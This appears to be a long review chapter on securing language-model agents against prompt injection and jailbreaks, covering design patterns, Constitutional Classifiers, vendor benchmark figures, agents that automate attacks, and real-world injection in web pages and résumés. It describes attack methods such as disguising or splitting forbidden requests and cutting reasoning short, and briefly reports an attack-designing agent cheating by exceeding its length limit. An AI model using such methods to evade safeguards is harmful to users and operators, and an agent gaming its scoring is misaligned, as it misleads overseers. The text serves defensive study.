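CaMeL is one example of a general principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to achieve this.

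| Pattern | How it works | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't act on anything it finds |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before it reads outside material | An injection can alter the content of a step |
| Map-reduce | A separate, restricted model reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | A document can get itself misclassified |
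| Dual model | The planning model handles outside text as named variables, without reading it | An injection can change a variable's value |
| Code then execute | The model writes a full program, as in CaMeL | An injection can alter the data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Instructions in any other text the model still sees |

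Suppose a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to their boss. Under "plan then execute", the agent plans in advance to read the calendar and then email the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can change the email's contents but not its recipient. In the map-reduce pattern, one model checks each file for an invoice, and a second step emails the invoices to the accounts department. An attacker can get a malicious file treated as an invoice, but could have achieved the same by sending a fake invoice.

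All six patterns work by preventing an agent from doing some things users might want. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that an agent built on current language models can be both general-purpose and reliably safe. How much usefulness an agent loses depends on its job. A customer-service chatbot that only needs to find an order or open the right settings page loses little by being limited to a fixed list of actions. An agent that writes software has to read unfamiliar code and documentation and respond to what it finds, and only one of the six patterns, the dual-model pattern, suited it.

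Asking the user to approve each sensitive action avoids some of these restrictions. But frequent requests defeat the purpose of automation, and tired users may approve actions they should have refused.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Restricting an agent's tools does not stop a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker and the harm is in the answer itself. Developers instead rely on guard classifiers, several of which failed when Nasr and colleagues attacked them. Anthropic has built and tested a more elaborate version for the narrow purpose of stopping its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

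*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. It might allow explanations of school chemistry but forbid advice on obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes large numbers of questions and answers on both kinds of subject. Programs then translate and reword these or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model invents further attacks. The developers train two classifiers on the results and on a collection of harmless conversations. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through.

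The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 took part. They spent more than 3,000 hours over two months and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, though some participants extracted harmful information.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a less strict version. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The share of ordinary requests that Claude refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Running this version took 23.7% more computation.

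In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try for a week to make a system of this kind answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

Conditions in the challenge helped the attackers. An automated grader immediately showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to build a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them and investigate users who repeatedly triggered them. Even so, a few days of public testing exposed a weakness in a defence with impressive average results.

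### The 2026 version

Attackers had often split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or had the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a single classifier to read the question and answer together. This takes more computation, so a lighter first check passes only suspicious conversations on to the full classifier.

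In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already calculates while writing its answer. It adds almost no computation and sends about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage. Because it uses the protected model's own calculations, a probe may also avoid the weakness that Ball and colleagues described in small filters.

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

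| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack messages | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| With a small classifier as first check | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| With a probe as first check | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

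The clearest improvement is in computation. If the earlier system added about as much computation as the 23.7% reported in 2025, the final one adds less than 1%. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but they measured a rate of only 0.073% for the earlier type of system, and both intermediate versions refused fewer requests than the final one.

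The evidence that the final system is more secure than the earlier one is suggestive, but chance could explain the difference. Attackers sent the final system 198,000 messages over about 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the earlier system's rate, that many messages would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version that uses a small classifier as its first check, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

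Disguising text to get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. One method of disguise reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32.3%. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the large difference between the two methods suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

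### How often attackers hijack current agents

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures on prompt injection. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, gave results from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with government institutes and several developers. The benchmark contains 28 realistic scenarios and 1,130 attacks that people wrote for a competition. The table shows how often an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts.

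| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran these tests itself, on both its own models and its competitors'. It tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the others may have had some, so that difference does not favour Claude. A more serious limitation is that the evaluation is static. The organisers chose attacks that worked on many models, and nobody adapted them to Opus 5.

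Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in three other settings. The coding and computer-use tests used a program that adjusts its attacks when they fail, although for coding it had made those adjustments against earlier models. In the browser test, professional red-teamers supplied the attacks. The safeguards include a probe that checks whatever the agent reads for injected instructions. For the browser test, Anthropic combined this probe with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and it calls the combination auto mode. The figures are for Opus 5 with its reasoning mode on.

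| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

With the safeguards on, fewer than one attempt in 500 succeeded in the coding test, but an attacker allowed 200 attempts still got through in a tenth of the scenarios.

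The surrounding system can prevent nearly all hijackings even when the model is easy to fool, at least against the attacks used in the browser tests. Without safeguards, attackers hijacked the older Opus 4.8 in 81 of 129 scenarios, but with auto mode on they succeeded in only one. For Mythos 5, the number fell from 71 to zero.

### What zero in 129 means

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took its headline from the browser result, though it pointed out that the zero applies only with auto mode on. Zero successes in a sample do not mean that the true rate is zero. If attackers could succeed in a share p of all scenarios like these, the chance of seeing no success in 129 of them would be:

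(1 − p)^129

A system that attackers could hijack in 1% of scenarios would have a 27% chance of passing the test. That chance falls to 5% when the hijack rate is about 2.3%, so the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

Counting all 1,290 attempts doesn't lower this limit much, because the ten attempts in each scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also scored zero, but that doesn't lower the limit either, because they faced the same 129 scenarios.

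The calculation treats the scenarios as a random sample of what the agent will meet, but attackers choose their own scenarios and can study the safeguards first. GPT-5 Mini, for example, resisted every attempt using AgentDojo's standard attack, but Nasr and colleagues got past it with an adaptive one. Anthropic had earlier paid outsiders to attack its newest models directly, but it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it published the card.

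### Other developers and independent tests

Figures from other developers are harder to interpret. VentureBeat compared what four companies had disclosed by about mid-2026. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks on its connections to outside services, and Google had published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3. Meta used the AgentDojo benchmark for its Llama models. Only Anthropic showed how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts.

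OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% against indirect prompt injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the score is the share of attacks that failed, about 2.9% succeeded. That rate can't be compared with Anthropic's 2.0%, which comes from a different set of attacks with 15 attempts allowed.

Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes layers similar to Anthropic's, with classifiers that scan incoming text and another check on actions. Because no detector catches everything, Google also uses fixed rules outside the model to restrict which web addresses the agent can open or send data to. These rules limit the damage even if every classifier fails, much as CaMeL's policies do.

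Outside tests are less reassuring than the developers' own. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, and one success is little evidence of how often an attack would work.

Zorz reports that standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the much smaller models that He and colleagues trained with PIPETTE, far below the 10% that persistent attackers could reach on the hardest tasks. The tests also showed that a filter can make an agent less useful. Under one attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE did, but it discarded each suspicious document along with the information the agent needed, and the agent completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks.

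In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), Bruce Schneier still considers prompt injection impossible to prevent in general, but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. When Anthropic ran the same test on successive models without safeguards, the share of successful browser attacks fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5, released about two months later. But Sonnet 5 did better than either, at 0.93%, although it is neither the newest nor the largest of these models. A company that upgrades its agent to a more capable model therefore can't assume that the new one will be harder to hijack.

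## Do automation and computing power favour attackers or defenders?

A small group of specialists broke most of the defences described so far. If software agents can do this work cheaply, attackers no longer need to be specialists, but developers can also use agents to attack every defence before releasing it.

### Agents that break image defences

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can break defences for image classifiers on their own. They searched ten years of papers and found 211 suitable defences with public code. Most of the code wouldn't run even after a few hours' work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a Google course, rewritten as exercises that are easy to analyse.

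The agent received a defence's code, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much each picture could be changed, and had to write a program that altered the pictures within that limit. The defence counted as broken if accuracy on the altered pictures fell below half its ordinary level. The last two rows of the table come from the later conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025).

| Agent's model | Exercises broken (of 24) | Real defences broken (of 51) |
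|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 6 or 9 defences |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first version gives two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real code, 6 in the text and 9 in a caption. By either figure, success on the exercises was a poor predictor of success on real code.

The agents worked in four steps, so their results show where they got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to accept an image and return probabilities. It obtained a gradient for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13, and made a repeated attack work on 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had a gradient. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. Giving an agent a published attack on the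 same defence hardly helped, which suggests that the agents lacked programming skill more than ideas.

These attempts were very cheap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.51 per defence. Even if it broke only six real defences, that is less than five dollars for each one it broke. These figures exclude the work people had already done to get the code running. The newest model in the table dates from 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do.

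### Agents that invent attack methods

In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed general attack methods instead of attacking one defence at a time. Each method is a program that searches for a short string of tokens to make a language model give a chosen answer. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of 33 published methods, along with a program that scored new ones using a fixed amount of computation. The agent proposed a method, ran it, studied the result and tried again, about 100 times per run.

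One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a downloadable guard classifier from OpenAI. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best method got 80% of these past the guard, and the best from a second, independent run got 75% past, compared with 47.5% for the strongest published method. Published methods had a lower loss on the original request but did worse on the new ones.

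The researchers also had the agent develop methods on three unrelated models, with random strings of tokens as the target output. They then used the best methods for prompt injection against the larger version of Meta SecAlign, which its developers had trained to resist such attacks. The agent's method succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best published method succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning. This comparison somewhat favours the agent, because the tuning program used only one model. The task was also simple, since the attacker only had to make the model output one particular word.

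The agent mostly recombined published ideas and adjusted their settings. When it started with only one older method and access to the internet, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full collection of methods. Late in one run, it also cheated by exceeding the length limit and searching for lucky random starting points, which improved its score but not its results on new requests. An agent based on GPT-5.5 copied ideas from another agent running on the same machines. Testers who use such agents therefore need hidden test cases and have to check that each attack stays within the threat model.

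*Claudini* proposes that surviving such a search should be the minimum test for any new defence. This seems reasonable for defences that expose a gradient, because the test is adaptive and needs little expert time. But it is only a minimum, because in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, people found attacks that automated search missed.

Automated searches also vary in strength by target. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated adaptive prompt injections against five defences that had stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent. It got past all of them except Progent, which restricts what an agent may do with its tools. But when *APEX* (2026) tried the same program against a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the program did little better than the original fixed attacks. *APEX*, which proposes a defence of its own, therefore left that result out of its adaptive tests. Reporting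 it as evidence of security would have misled readers.

### How to read an offence-defence curve

Both sides can also use more computation. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. Without adversarial training, larger models were often but not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to under 20% for the largest, while on spam one Pythia model was easier to attack than another about a fiftieth of its size. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also found that size alone does not consistently help.

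More computation helped both sides. Attackers who searched longer succeeded more often, even against adversarially trained models. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. To compare the two effects, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation the defender has spent on adversarial training.

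Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker needs √D hours of computing against a small model and 5√D hours against a large one, where D is the number of hours the defender has spent on training:

| Defender's training | Attacker's cost, small model | Attacker's cost, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours |
| 400 hours | 20 hours | 100 hours |
| 1,600 hours | 40 hours | 200 hours |

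For either model, the defender must use four times as much computing to double the amount the attacker needs. If the defender of the small model goes from 100 hours to 400 and the attacker goes from 10 to 40, the attacker has twice the computing needed for a 2% success rate, and so will succeed more often than that. Both curves are straight lines with a slope of one half on a chart where each step along either axis multiplies the amount of computing by ten. Any slope below 1 means that the attacker gains when both sides increase their computing in the same proportion.

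But the defender can also change models. If the defender moves from the small model with 100 hours of training to the large one with 400, the attacker needs 100 hours instead of 10, a tenfold increase for four times the training. The attacker can therefore have the advantage on each model's curve while the defender still gains by moving to a larger model.

Howe and colleagues found this pattern in their data on spam. The slope was below 1 for every model, but the curves for larger models were higher. The researchers suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, but that extrapolates a long way from models that are small by current standards. Part of the shift may also occur because every step of an attack has to run the larger model, while the defender's figure leaves out the compute used to build it.

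The defender also has to train against the right kind of attack. In these experiments, the attacker normally added text at the end of the input. When the researchers moved the added text to the beginning, the earlier training did not reliably protect any of the models.

The slope also doesn't show which side uses more computing power in total. The defender trains once, whereas the attacker in this study searched separately for each input. In the invented example, the small model takes 400 hours to train. An attacker who needs a new search for each of 1,000 messages would spend 20,000 hours against it, but one who finds a single attack that works on all of them would spend only 20.

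### Longer reasoning as a defence

Developers can also use more computation while the model is running. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI with o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason in text before they answer. They let the models reason for longer, without training them on the attacks.

In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker might try to make the model answer 42, or give the right answer plus one. More reasoning usually brought the attack success rate close to zero, and it had a similar effect on attacks that hid instructions in web pages. Unlike adversarial training, more reasoning also tends to improve performance on ordinary tasks.

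Longer reasoning made o1-preview harder for people to attack but left it far from fully protected. Forty red-teamers attacked the model at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. Attacks that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

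Zaremba and colleagues also found several cases where more reasoning did not help, or where attackers could turn it to their advantage:

- **Ambiguous requests.** An automated attacker reworded forbidden requests until answering them no longer clearly broke the rules. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. The researchers blame a mismatch between the rules and the automated judge, but a model can't reason its way to a line that nobody has drawn.
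- **Cutting the reasoning short.** Some attacks made the model think less. This worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview, and a developer can watch for unusually short reasoning.
- **Wasting the reasoning.** A model sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops. At most settings, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of cases than in typical ones, so long reasoning is no guarantee of careful reasoning.
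- **Direct control of the model's inputs.** An attacker who could set the numbers that represent words, without any limit on their size, soon succeeded almost every time. Ordinary users of a commercial service can't do this.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment with twelve open models. QwQ-32B, whose prompt told it to ignore injected instructions, ignored about 35% of them when limited to 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Extra reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, so it works better as an addition to adversarial training than as a replacement.

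Showing users a model's reasoning creates another risk. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning for forbidden content, one model's score fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. This matters if the model is protecting a password, because users can read any password that appears in the reasoning. It matters less for prompt injection, where the attacker usually wants the model to take an action. The researchers accept that the practical risk depends on the attacker's goal.

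### What decides who gains more

Automation and computing power may favour attackers because a released model is a fixed target. Attackers can run many searches that each take little computing power, keep whatever works and wait for better agents. But defenders may have the advantage because they can run the same searches before release, train on what they find and then control who uses the system. Some defenders already run such searches. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* describes how Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 with automated campaigns of up to 200 attempts.

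Whether automation and computing power favour attackers depends largely on whether they can download the model. The methods in *Claudini* need a gradient, so for a closed model only the developer, or someone the developer trusts, can apply them directly. Outsiders must rely on transfer attacks or on trial and error through the service. If the parameters are public, anyone can search for attacks for as long as they like without leaving a record, and the developer can't withdraw copies already downloaded.

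For closed services, the number of attempts matters more. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 100 would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others. These figures support Evtimov and colleagues' advice to cut users off after a few suspicious inputs.

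Defenders also need to find the same attacks as their opponents. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together discovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many successful inputs as the best single model, although they also had three times as many attempts. A developer who tests with only one attacking model could therefore miss many attacks that another would find.

The remaining question is how quickly developers can fix what they missed. Suppose attackers find r new attacks a day on average, at random times, and the developer takes T days to stop each one. The share of time during which at least one attack works is:

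1 − e^(−rT)

With one new attack a month and three days to fix it, the system is open to attack about 10% of the time. If automation makes attackers ten times faster, the figure rises to 63%. To get back to 10%, the developer would have to fix each attack in about seven hours, which may be possible with a new filter but probably not by retraining a large model. If the developer instead found and fixed 80% of these attacks before release, the system would be open 18% of the time with three-day fixes. If users download a model and never update it, fixes never reach it, so an attack that works once will keep working.

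## What does defence require besides better algorithms?

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far. Spammers, fraudsters and job applicants who want to fool a machine-learning system usually use simpler methods, and the companies that run these systems give priority to defending against those.

### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in the records of a security company whose detector recognises phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 to human analysts because its classifications were uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these before they had 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector.

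The phishers had blurred the logo on 23 of the 100 pages, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. Phishers have used such simple tricks against text-reading software for decades, and none of them requires computing a gradient. The researchers concede that they can't prove how the phishers made any particular page. Their sample also leaves out every page that the detector confidently misclassified, which would include the most successful attacks.

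In a 2021 contest, entrants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded on every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries, and by that measure the team that used 320 did best. But that team had two people and finished on the last of 42 days, while the team that used 608 was one person who finished on day 12. The team that used 9,982 had probably automated the work and spent little time on it.

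Attackers rarely face a model on its own. At Facebook, the classifier that looked for forbidden content was the last of four layers, after ones that looked for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour. The first layer blocked the rapid repeated queries that black-box attacks need, and a blocked spammer usually couldn't tell which layer had caught them. Most research leaves out the rest of the system. Only 20% of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed included experiments on real systems, and 27% did not mention costs.

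### Why practitioners put other threats first

Surveys from 2020 to 2022, summarised by Apruzzese and colleagues, found little concern about attacks on machine-learning systems. When Kumar and colleagues questioned 28 companies, most participants did not know how to respond to such attacks. Sun and colleagues found that 41% of the machine-learning phone apps they studied had no protection for their models. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) sorted practitioners' answers into categories that included "other threat more likely" and "externalization of responsibility".

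Some of this is ignorance, but some is reasonable judgement. Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the hard part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable marks, not optimising an adversarial example. He predicted that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them on a large scale. That may be true of mass attacks, but researchers often have in mind a patient attacker with a single target.

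*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that practitioners don't worry much about attacks because they give outsiders little access to their models. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about network intrusion detection systems, which outsiders can't freely query.

Reports of real attacks are also scarce. The consultancy Gartner predicted in 2020 that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports, and got only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Victims may not notice such attacks or keep quiet about them, so the true number could be much higher, but nothing suggests it came close to Gartner's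 forecast.

### Does this still hold for language models?

An attacker can write a prompt injection in ordinary English, without computing gradients or using special software. People have begun to do so outside the laboratory. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some scientists used hidden prompts in 2025 to influence the peer review of their papers.

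Their own study covers 196,682 résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ. About 1% contained text that applicants had hidden from human readers, for example in white letters on a white background. More than 90% of these hidden passages listed skills or invented experience rather than giving instructions. If only hidden instructions count as prompt injection, fewer than one résumé in 1,000 contained it. Much of this is an old trick, since hidden keywords would also work on older software that only matches words. The share of résumés with hidden text jumped in 2024 and fell slightly in the most recent year, though the number of such résumés kept growing.

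Such text is much rarer on the web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses in a web archive from October 2025 and found injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. The sites' own operators had written about 80% of them. Across all the study's sources, 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases, and common aims were to protect content from AI systems, identify bots and improve a site's reputation. When 13 models were tested on summarising such pages, small models given plain text followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time. Models followed them at most about 1% of the time when the input kept the page's structure.

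Google ran a similar search and found mostly pranks, advertising and attempts to keep AI systems out. A few pages tried to steal data or delete files, but Google saw little sign of the advanced methods researchers had published. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google does not say how many there were. The security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tools, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

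Both searches started from known phrases, so they would have missed most injections that avoid those phrases. They also did not cover private email, where an attacker can target one person's agent. The evidence therefore shows that simple attacks are in use, but it can't rule out sophisticated ones.

Even if most attackers still use simple methods, that is less reassuring for language models than for image classifiers, because people writing attacks by hand got past every defence in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues. Google also expects attacks to become more common as agents gain abilities worth hijacking and attackers automate their work.

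### Making an attack cost more than it earns

An operator can protect a system by making an attack take more effort than it is worth, even if the attack remains possible. Evtimov and colleagues take this idea from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, who called it the principle of work factor. For example, if a system takes its pictures from a camera instead of accepting uploads, an attacker has to make a physical object or project an image and can't simply change any pixel. Video makes the attack harder still, because the model's output for such an object tends to change from frame to frame, and the operator can treat those changes as a warning.

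Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt costs an attacker $0.05, succeeds 1% of the time and earns $20 when it works. The attacker needs 100 attempts on average, which cost $5, so each success brings a profit of $15. An attack pays whenever:

success rate × payoff > cost per attempt

To remove the profit by improving the model alone, the developer would have to cut the success rate from 1% to 0.25%. The operator can get the same result by closing accounts. If it closes an account after k failed attempts and a new account costs $2, the average cost of a success is:

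0.05 / 0.01 + 2 / (1 − 0.99^k)

The first part pays for the attempts and the second for the accounts.

| Failed attempts before a ban | Average cost of a success | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| No bans | $5.00 | $15.00 |
| 100 | $8.15 | $11.85 |
| 10 | $25.92 | −$5.92 |
| 3 | $72.34 | −$52.34 |

A ban after ten failures makes the attack lose money, even though the model is still just as easy to fool. Google takes this kind of measure by disabling accounts that abuse its Gemini models.

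A rate limit reduces how many successes the attacker can get before the operator responds, though it doesn't change the cost of each one. Without bans, each attempt in the example earns $0.15 on average. Suppose the attack costs $1,000 to develop and the operator takes a week to stop it. At 10,000 attempts a day, the attacker earns $10,500. A limit of 20 attempts a day reduces that to $21, far less than the development cost. The operator could also make the attack unprofitable without a rate limit by stopping it within 16 hours.

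These measures depend on accounts being hard to get. An attacker who bought 500 accounts for only $1,000 could make 10,000 attempts a day despite a limit of 20 per account. The operator also has to recognise failed attempts, and will sometimes ban honest users by mistake. If a success is worth $50,000, as a fraudulent payment might be, none of the costs in the table would deter the attacker. The operator would have to reduce the payoff instead, for example by limiting what the agent can pay without approval.

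An attacker's benefit can also fall when other people use the same attack. *ResumeShield* (2026) describes experiments in which hidden self-promotional text improved an applicant's ranking when candidates were similar and few of them cheated, but stopped helping once cheating became widespread. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that an attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss. The employer may still be worse off when the hidden text no longer helps applicants, because its rankings now depend partly on that text.

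### Running a system that attackers will sometimes fool

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, mostly from a public collection by the research organisation MITRE. It argues that operators can often manage the risk with measures outside machine learning, such as checking a model's predictions and restricting how people use them.

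To defend a system, an operator needs an up-to-date list of everything the model can read and do. Forcepoint considers a browser assistant low risk if it can only summarise pages, but high risk if it can send emails, run commands or make payments. The list should also include the software that receives the model's output. Evtimov and colleagues examined deployed systems and often found the vulnerability in the code that combined several models' answers. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next had to process data it was never designed for.

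Defence also requires action from suppliers. The energy company GE Vernova requires its suppliers to keep a catalogue of trusted data sources to protect against poisoning and backdoors, according to *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the largest companies respond to AI risks.

Logs let the operator find out what happened. Apruzzese and colleagues could study phishing only because a security company had kept the pages its detector was unsure about. A useful log for an agent would record what the agent read, which tools it used, and which versions of the model and its filters were running.

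Suppose hidden text in customers' emails makes a support agent issue refunds it shouldn't. The operator might respond as follows:

1. Switch off the refund tool and leave the rest of the agent running.
2. Search the logs for other refunds that followed similar emails.
3. Add a filter for the attack, and test it on reworded versions and on ordinary emails.
4. Restore the tool with a limit on the size of refunds.
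5. Add the attack to the tests and training data for the next model.

The first step takes minutes if the developer has built a switch for each tool, but the last may take months. If a new model caused the problem, the operator can go back to the old one, provided it is still available and doesn't have a worse weakness. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, treats defending against prompt injection as a continuing job.

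### GARD and the NIST taxonomy

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, set up a programme to improve the defences themselves because existing ones protected only against attacks chosen in advance (DARPA, 2019). In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA asked for theory, algorithms and methods of evaluation. Intel, which led one GARD team with Georgia Tech, described its part as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort.

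GARD's best-known results are tools for testing. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, lists the Armory test platform, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a dataset of physical adversarial patches, and training materials. The toolbox already existed, and DARPA (2021) said the programme was developing it into a standard. GARD's manager, quoted by MeriTalk, pointed to cryptography as a field that had improved by letting outsiders attack its work. He told ExecutiveGov (2021) that the aim was to help researchers avoid common mistakes.

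These tools address faulty testing, which made many weak defences look strong. But Armory mainly runs known attacks, so a developer who uses only Armory is still doing a static evaluation. GARD originally aimed for defences that work against attacks in general, but the list contains none.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, whose current edition NIST published in March 2025, has the more modest aim of giving future standards and guides a common language. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge and by the stage of a system's life, and describes ways to mitigate them. Papers don't always use terms the same way. Apruzzese and colleagues found one that called an attacker who knew the model but not its training data "white-box", and another that called much the same attacker "gray-box". A shared vocabulary makes claims easier to compare, but it doesn't set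 a required level of security or oblige anyone to test a system.

The EU's AI Act goes further for the systems it classes as high-risk. Once Article 15 applies, it will require these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. How well this protects them will depend largely on how regulators interpret "appropriate". If regulators accept a test against a fixed list of attacks, a company could comply with a defence that an adaptive attacker would break.

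### Bounties, disclosure and permission to test

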